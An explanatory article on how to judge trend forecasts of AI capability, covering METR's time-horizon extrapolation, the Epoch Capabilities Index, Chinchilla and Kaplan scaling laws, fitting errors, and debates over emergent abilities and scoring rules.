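# What makes a trend forecast of AI capability credible

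## What is a trend forecast of AI capability made of?

A trend forecast of AI capability predicts what future AI systems will be able to do by fitting a curve to measurements of earlier systems and extending it. This is called trend extrapolation. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting text. The measurements may be scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), errors in predicting text, or the length of the tasks a model can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, have committed to choosing their safeguards according to what their models can do. These developers therefore need to forecast roughly when the next safeguard will be required.

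The same paper contains one of the most widely shared forecasts of this kind, and it is simple enough to examine part by part. The forecast comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), a summary for general readers, reported that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months over six years. (An agent is a model that can act, for instance by running commands and editing files.) Kwa and colleagues extended that trend to tasks that take a person a month, and forecast that agents would be able to complete them at some point between late 2028 and early 2031.

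### The parts of METR's forecast

The quantity measured is the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to rewrite a slow financial program to run on graphics chips. The researchers timed skilled professionals attempting most of the tasks, then ran each model about eight times on each task. METR has kept adding to the suite, and its November 2026 update brought in far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

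The horizontal axis shows the date each developer announced its model. It could have shown training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train the model, and this choice greatly affects what the forecast means.

The functional form is the shape of curve the forecast assumes, in this case an exponential. Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date), but both fitted the data points badly.

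The fitting window, the span of past data used to fit the curve, runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and includes only 11 frontier models. Fitting the whole window gave a central estimate of late 2029 for the one-month date. Fitting only the six models from 2024 and 2025 put half of the probability much earlier, in 2027 and early 2028.

The forecaster also has to choose a threshold, in this case 167 hours, roughly the working hours in a month. Nothing on a curve of time horizons marks 167 hours as special, so the choice needs an argument, and Kwa and colleagues gave two. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had written that an AI able to outdo most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks would exceed human performance at writing large applications, founding start-ups and making new scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long a new employee takes to start being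 useful. Both arguments are about what a one-month horizon would mean, so a reader can accept the curve and still doubt them. For example, Ngo's argument concerns knowledge work in general, while METR's tasks cover software and research engineering, and an AI meets the threshold if it succeeds at month-long tasks only half the time.

The last part is the stated uncertainty. The researchers made 10,000 slightly altered copies of their data, for instance by redrawing the tasks and runs at random and adding noise to the human times. They refitted the line to each copy and noted when it crossed 167 hours. The middle 80% of those dates spans about two years, from late 2028 to early 2031. That interval covers only noise in the past trend. It leaves out any future change in the growth rate and any gap between the test tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues say together account for most of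 their uncertainty. The dates are therefore conditional on the trend continuing and holding for real software work, but people who repeat them often leave out those conditions.

### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double on a fitted exponential. Kwa and colleagues give a worked case that anyone can check by hand. OpenAI's model o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes. Double that and it is 78 minutes, then 156, then 312 (a little over five hours). After eight doublings it is 9,984 minutes, or 166 hours, which is the one-month threshold almost exactly. At 218 days per doubling, the figure they use for this example, eight doublings take 4.8 years and end in the autumn of 2029. In general:

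time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The base-2 logarithm counts doublings. This is why forecasters draw these charts on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. On an ordinary scale, GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and GPT-4's of a few minutes would both lie along the bottom, and the chart would seem to show no progress until about 2024. On a logarithmic scale, an exponential becomes a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line by ordinary regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the release date, and got a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249.

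In this formula, an error in the slope of the trend line changes the forecast for a distant threshold far more than an error in its height. If METR's tasks overstate the models' abilities and every true horizon is half the measured one, reaching a one-month horizon takes one more doubling, or about seven months. Even a tenfold error adds only 3.3 doublings, or about two years. But if the doubling time from now on is twice as long as it has been, the wait doubles from 4.8 years to 9.6. METR's data are fairly well suited to estimating the slope, since a batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises all the models' horizons together and leaves the slope much the same.

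### How the main measures work

To get a horizon from a model's successes and failures, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. A computer finds the h and β that best match the model's record over all the tasks.

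Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most capable model in the March 2025 data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures give a β of almost exactly 1 (with natural logarithms), so the formula simplifies to h ÷ (h + t). For a 15-minute task that gives 59 ÷ 74, or 80%, as it should. For a four-hour task it gives 59 ÷ 299, or 20%, and for an eight-hour task 11%. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore fails many shorter tasks and occasionally completes much longer ones. The formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found this to be roughly true except between 2 and 30 minutes.

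The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though readers often take it for the time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the human in the comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, not an employee who knows the code. Even at a 50% success rate, an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

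The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the other measure that forecasters extend most often. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, computes it from 41 benchmarks, because any single benchmark soon reaches saturation: the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. The index is a latent score, meaning one that nobody observes directly and that a statistician infers from its effects, much as an examiner infers ability in mathematics from marks on different papers. The formula resembles METR's:

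expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. All three are unknown at the start. Epoch AI has a large table of models' benchmark scores, with many empty cells because few models take every test. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the filled cells. Models that took both an old test and a new one make it possible to compare the two tests. If several of them score 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one, the new test must be harder, and the formula gives roughly how much harder. Chains of such overlaps place a model from 2020 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they took none of the same tests.

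Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. Conversely, a model that scores 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI has an ECI of about 150. Real scores never point to a single ECI this closely, so Epoch AI publishes a range around each estimate. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. For example, adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

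METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human, while Epoch AI infers the difficulty of a benchmark from the models' own scores. METR's unit is easier to understand. Epoch AI's method covers more subjects, but an ECI score of 150 means nothing until it is compared with another model's. Epoch AI's method doesn't use release dates to calculate capability, so any regular growth over time is a finding rather than an assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, found that the frontier had risen roughly linearly, by 0.55 of the method's original units a year. METR's trend is exponential mostly because it uses a different unit. Epoch AI notes that when the index was launched, a gain of five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in ECI corresponds to exponential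 growth in the time horizon. Describing progress as "linear" or "exponential" is therefore not very informative unless the measure is named.

In model training, loss is the model's average error when it predicts text, so lower is better. The model gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word), and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If a model always gave the right word a probability of 1/8, its loss would be about 2.1. Raising that probability to 1/4 would reduce the loss to about 1.4.

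Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It rose at least 10,000-fold for the most impressive language models between GPT-2 and early 2025, according to figures that Kwa and colleagues cite. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, data or compute. It is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss that more compute could still remove.

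### A larger model or a later year

Scaling laws support a different kind of prediction from METR's, of the form "if you spend this much compute on this recipe, you will get this loss". A developer trains several small models by one recipe, meaning the same architecture, data mix and training method, and changes only the scale. The developer then fits a curve and predicts the loss of a much larger model built the same way. One task in METR's own suite is a small version of this. The contestant, human or AI, may train models with less than 10¹⁶ FLOP each, and must work out the best design for a model trained with 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, at least fifty times as much, and predict its loss. Anyone with the compute can test a scaling-law prediction in the time one training run takes. If it fails, either the curve was wrong or one of a short list of things that were supposed to stay fixed has changed.

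When a forecast plots AI capability against date, the date stands in for everything that changed over those years: more compute, better algorithms, different data, more money, and new kinds of training. METR's line treats GPT-2 and o1 as points on the same trend, although GPT-2 only continued text, whereas o1 was trained with rewards for correct outcomes and spends extra compute while it works on an answer. The line's slope is the combined pace of all those causes between 2019 and 2025. The line will continue straight only if their combined pace stays the same, either because each continues or because one speeds up as another slows.

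Kwa and colleagues expected further training in long sequences of action to speed the trend up, limits on compute to slow it somewhat, and the automation of AI research to speed it up again once horizons reached tens of hours. They acknowledge that their trend line and its interval do not account for any of these effects. Ho and colleagues similarly warn that their extrapolation, which runs to October 2028, does not account for what drives the trend.

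A good record for scaling laws is weak support for a forecast of what AI will be able to do by a given date. It shows that compute has regular effects when a developer holds other factors constant. A forecast for 2029 also depends on how much compute developers will buy that year, which depends on chips, electricity and capital.

### Credible forecasts and lucky ones

The credibility of a forecast depends on what the forecaster knew and did when making it, and on how well the same method does over many cases. A single outcome is weak evidence, because a random guess can turn out right and a well-calibrated 80% interval should miss one time in five. METR's interval will have missed if models reach one-month tasks in 2027 and held if they reach them in 2030, but neither result alone would settle whether the forecast deserved belief in March 2025.

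A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If they give 80% intervals for fifty outcomes, about forty should fall inside. If only twenty-five do, the forecaster is overconfident, and if all fifty do, the intervals are too wide. A well-calibrated forecaster can still give intervals too wide to be useful, so the better of two calibrated forecasters is the one with the narrower intervals. Checking calibration requires a collection of forecasts whose outcomes are known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, lists the lack of such a collection among the field's main weaknesses. Counting forecasts can also overstate the evidence, because ten predictions for ten different years, all read off the same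 fitted line, will tend to succeed or fail together and amount to little more than one test.

Forecasters usually backtest a trend instead of waiting to see whether it holds. They fit the curve only to what was known by some past date, then compare its predictions with what followed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, does this with METR's data. It fits the trend to frontier models released before AI coding agents took off and compares it with the models measured later. The paper also states that a good match in the past cannot validate predictions about the future.

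Kwa and colleagues ran a related check by extending their trend back to older models. Their first results covered only models from 2023 to 2025, on tasks of a minute or longer, and gave a doubling time of 191 days. They then wrote a set of tasks lasting seconds to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 as well, and the resulting six-year trend had a similar doubling time of 212 days. The older models could easily have fallen far from the trend, so the agreement is some evidence for it. It is still weaker evidence than a correct forecast, because the researchers already knew roughly how weak the old models were.

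Hindsight also affects backtests in less obvious ways, such as through the choice of metric. METR published its time horizon metric in 2025, and nobody in 2022 had the task suite, the human timings or the idea of plotting this quantity. A backtest that starts in 2022 can fit the curve without the later data points, but it still uses a metric that someone chose after seeing how AI had progressed.

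## How well do scaling laws predict a model's loss?

The best published scaling-law predictions come within one percent of the larger model's actual loss. Most of a language model's loss would remain however much compute the developer used, so a one-percent error in the total is a larger percentage of the part that compute can reduce. One influential scaling law also led developers to build models far too large for their training data.

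### From small runs to a large one

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, the word fragments that make up training text. The researchers recorded each model's final loss and had a program search for the constants that made one formula match all the results:

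L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because the next word can't always be predicted. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

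People usually call this the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives:

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, which for Chinchilla comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If a developer has ten times as much compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by √10, or about 3.2 times, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The parameter and data terms fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss is about 1.86.

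Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by 0.07, which is 29% of the loss that more compute could still remove but only 4% of the total. A forecast of no improvement would be wrong by 4% of the total loss, and an error of 1% would equal a quarter of the improvement. Most papers report errors as a percentage of total loss, which makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

### Kaplan against Chinchilla

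Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, and some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Their law for compute was L = (C₀/C)^0.05, where C₀ is a fitted constant. It has no irreducible term, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the whole predicted loss by 11%, and the prediction eventually approaches zero, which is impossible for real text. The simpler law still works well over the range researchers can test. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found an exponent near 0.05 in nearly every study that leaves out the irreducible term.

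The two groups disagreed on how to divide additional compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both by about the same factor. Developers at first followed Kaplan. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on over four times the data, using the same compute. It outperformed Gopher on nearly every test. The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.98 for a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens. A model with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would reach that loss with about a third of the compute.

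Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about how fast the best model size grows with compute. Both fitted the growth as a power of compute, C^a, but Kaplan's exponent a was 0.73 and Hoffmann's was about 0.50. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They had left out the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. That layer is a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a small one, and Kaplan's models ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. Pearce and Song recalculated Hoffmann's Chinchilla law without the embedding parameters over the same range of sizes and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

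In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's setup, then changed one thing at a time, using over 900 training runs. The table gives their results on one of two datasets, along with R², the share of the variation the fitted line accounts for.

| Setup | Exponent a | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 0.999 |
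| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer to each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The learning rate is the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters. It rises from near zero during warmup, at the start of training, and gradually falls later, during decay. Learning-rate decay turned out to contribute little to the disagreement, although Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed it. Kaplan's exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73, which is why the table starts so high.

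The fit was nearly perfect at every stage, including the first, where the exponent was furthest from Chinchilla's, so a forecaster could not have detected the mistakes from the fit alone. The mistakes affected small models more than large ones. Leaving out the last layer, for instance, understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Because the errors shrank smoothly as model size increased, the line stayed straight but its slope changed, which matters most for distant forecasts.

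Kaplan's law also shows how a scaling law can mislead when used for the wrong purpose. It described the losses of models trained in a particular way, and Pearce and Song showed that it was roughly consistent with Chinchilla's law at small scale. Developers relied on a stronger claim when they used it to decide how best to train a much larger model.

### Checking the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between model size and data by three methods. Two gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49. The third, based on the formula above, gave 0.46 with an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500.

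The original data were not public, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 usable data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts. Refitting the formula gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The exponent for model size came to 0.51, with an 80% interval about fifty times wider than the published one. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which gave a value so small that the program stopped searching too early. It also stopped too early on every resampled copy of the data used to calculate the published interval, so the constants barely varied between copies.

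*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), by a second group, recovered the points again with a more precise method and found that the interval should have been more than forty times wider. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each refit from the values already fitted, which it describes as a common shortcut.

The refitted formula still supports the main conclusion, that model size and data should grow together, and it is more consistent with how Chinchilla was trained. The published formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20. The refitted formula also implies about 20.

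Predictions of the loss itself changed more. The published formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, 1.86 for ten times the compute and 1.81 for a hundred times. The refitted formula predicts 1.97, 1.92 and 1.89. Its irreducible loss is 1.82, so it rules out the published formula's prediction of 1.81 at any scale. Both formulas have the same functional form and were fitted to largely the same training runs. Rounding also matters. With the unrounded published constants, the prediction for Chinchilla is 1.92 instead of 1.94, a difference of about a fifth of the gain from ten times the compute.

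### Predictions tested on larger runs

The best-known successful prediction is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible term to smaller models trained by the same method as GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used this fit, and no partial results from the run, to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The smaller models had used between about a ten-billionth and a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the fit covered about six orders of magnitude and the prediction extended it by four more.

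OpenAI made this long extrapolation before the result was known. The report calls the prediction highly accurate, and its chart shows GPT-4 on the fitted line, but the report doesn't state the size of the error. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

More recent tests give exact errors for much smaller models. *Predict before you train* (2026) studied models trained on simulated and recorded particle collisions instead of text. It fitted a law to 136 combinations of compute and model size, none above 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and then trained five larger models. The average error was 0.26% and the largest 0.66%. *InfoLaw* (2026) tested a law for language models trained on repeated data of mixed quality. On new data mixtures and models of up to 7 billion parameters, the average error was 0.15% and the largest 0.96%. If the errors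 on a model like Chinchilla were similar, the average would be small compared with the reduction in loss from ten times the compute, but the largest would be about a quarter of that reduction.

Errors generally grow with distance from the fitted runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent has an effect proportional to the logarithm of that distance. For example, if the true exponent is 0.01 smaller than the fitted one, the predicted removable loss is about 4% too low at 100 times the compute and about 9% too low at 10,000 times. Uncertainty about the irreducible loss is another source of error.

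*Skaling* (2026) measured the effect on existing training runs. The Chinchilla formula, fitted to a full grid of model sizes and data sizes, had about three times as much error far outside the grid as within it. The paper proposes a modified formula in which model size and data interact, as they do in Kaplan's. This formula halved the error within the grid but hardly improved the most distant predictions. When fitted to a sparser, L-shaped set of runs, though, it cut the error on those distant predictions to about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. How much the choice of formula matters therefore depends on which models the developer has trained.

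### Why loss is predictable

Researchers who fit scaling laws can choose their data points. They can train more small models where the curve is uncertain, and they can vary model size and the amount of training data separately to measure the effect of each. METR, by contrast, has to wait for companies to release new frontier models.

The developer also keeps the training recipe fixed, so few other factors can affect the loss. Forecasters can use scaling laws without knowing why loss follows a power law, though researchers have proposed several theories.

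Loss is also unusually smooth because it averages so many predictions. Porian and colleagues, for example, evaluated each model on 160 million tokens. A slight improvement in the probabilities lowers the loss even if the model's most likely next word stays the same. OpenAI chose to predict loss partly because it is less noisy than other measures. Predicting a model's performance on a task people care about is considerably harder.

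### Where the predictions fail

Careless tuning of the small models is a common cause of failed predictions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. At each size, it tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a developer chooses before training. No scaling law was visible when the best of 4 combinations was used at each size. With the best of 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and it predicted accurately only with the best of 256. Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

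Poor tuning raises the losses of small models most, which makes loss appear to fall faster with scale than it does and makes the forecast too optimistic. Lourie and colleagues argue that experiments that use little compute can still show which of two designs scales better, but they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss itself.

The small models may also be too similar. If a developer always uses 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data rise together and the fit can't properly separate their effects. The fitted law may then mispredict the loss of a smaller model trained on more data, which the developer might later want because it would be cheaper to run. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), Chinchilla-type laws fitted at a single ratio had a typical error of 0.24 on models with other ratios, but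 a calculated uncertainty of only 0.05. Kaplan-type laws had an error of 0.37 and about the same calculated uncertainty. The uncertainty calculation allowed for noise in the data but not for the fitted law being wrong at other ratios.

The range of models included in a fit also affects the result. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) refitted scaling laws to three sets of training runs, varying one choice at a time. The estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters at large scale was below 18 when they kept only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they kept only models with more than 22. Leaving out models larger than about 100 million parameters also changed the recommended ratio considerably. Hoffmann and colleagues had earlier found that the line relating the lowest achievable loss to compute was slightly curved in their own data, so small and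 large models gave different projections.

The Chinchilla law assumes that almost every token is new to the model, which stops being true when data is scarce. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need over 200 trillion tokens. A developer who can't find that much text has to repeat some of it or use lower-quality text, and the original formula doesn't account for how much a repeated token reduces the loss. *InfoLaw* shows that a scaling law can include the effects of repetition and data quality, but only after researchers have trained models under those conditions and measured the results.

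Finally, the developer may change the training recipe. A better optimizer or a new data mix can produce a curve with different constants, and forecasters can't estimate those constants from models trained with the old recipe. A law fitted in 2022 could still describe models trained by the 2022 method perfectly but be of little use for predicting the loss of a model trained today.

### How complete is the published record?

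Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most didn't report any meaningful test of their law. Only 19 provided analysis code, and only 13 involved models with more than 2 billion parameters. They also found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be extended before it becomes inaccurate.

The largest training runs are the hardest tests of scaling laws, and the companies running them decide which results to publish. OpenAI reported its prediction of GPT-4's loss after the prediction had succeeded. A company whose prediction failed would have little reason to announce it, so the published successes don't show how often such predictions come true.

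Companies also use these predictions to check that training is going well. If a large run's loss rises above the predicted curve, engineers may look for a fault, fix it and restart from an earlier point. This is sensible, but it makes the finished model more likely to match the forecast. A fair measure of how often the predictions succeed would have to include the runs that engineers corrected or abandoned.

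## How well do scaling laws predict what a model can do?

Scaling laws predict a model's abilities much less reliably than they predict its loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions rather than predicting text, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%).

Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and few of those tokens involve any particular ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. For a model like Chinchilla, that is about 0.02% of the total, far less than the typical error of the best published predictions, so the loss curve hardly shows that the model has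 learned arithmetic. Loss can also fall a good deal without any improvement in arithmetic, because the model has become better at predicting something else.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In one example, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, did the same at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³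 FLOP did much better.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored at chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without such a redesign, after training with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A forecaster who extended GPT-3's flat trend would have predicted no progress, and the developers' explanation would have made that forecast seem reasonable.

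Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in language models' test scores come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all ten are right (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong tokens |
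|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from five to three, but the share of fully correct answers rises only from about 0.1% to 3%. A smaller rise in p, from 0.8 to 0.95, then adds 49 percentage points to that share. Small tests make the improvement look even more sudden, because they can miss low success rates. With p at 0.6, a model that answers 100 such questions will more likely than not score zero.

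Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors on neighbouring tokens aren't really independent, but their results matched the simple model that assumes independence. They tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped at the largest size. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance on full answers.

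Many of the claimed cases of sudden improvement came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of those cases appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other requires the model to give the right choice the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

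Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved even among small models that scored near chance. But they couldn't predict from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that scores jumped on classification tasks, which have no long answers that could earn partial credit.

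Other researchers found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues scored partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability given to the right answer all began to improve only when the model's loss on its training text dropped below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that scoring can create false jumps, but still reports discontinuous behaviour using continuous measures of what happens inside small models.

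Forecasting remains difficult even where the scoring explains the jump. Predicting p and converting it into a score is better than extrapolating from scores of zero, but the conversion magnifies errors. If a forecaster expects p to reach 0.95 and it reaches only 0.90, they will predict that the model gets 60% of ten-token answers right, when it gets 35%. Reporting only the smoother measure doesn't solve this, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. And where Du and colleagues' threshold applies, results from models below it don't reveal the coming improvement on any of the three measures.

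Repeated attempts can sometimes reveal a trend that ordinary testing misses. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues gave small models many attempts at HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. On one hard problem, models with up to 0.2 billion parameters never succeeded. A model with 0.5 billion succeeded about once in 1,600 attempts, one with 0.9 billion once in 530, and one with 1.5 billion once in 120. A single attempt per model would almost certainly have produced only failures. On an easier problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 80% over the same range of sizes. An average of the two rates would mostly have followed the easier problem, flattening as the models mastered it, just as they were starting to solve the hard one.

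### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 4% and the three wrong ones 3%, 2% and 1%, with the remaining 90% going to text that isn't among the choices. It picks the right answer. A larger model might give the right answer 8% and the wrong ones 10%, 1% and 1%. Its loss on the right answer is lower because the probability has doubled, but it gets the question wrong.

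In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly the models' scores correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total for all the choices, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered it further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

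The Brier score had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, but it didn't restore the lost correlation with compute, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. Changing the scoring can therefore remove a sudden jump without making the result predictable from compute.

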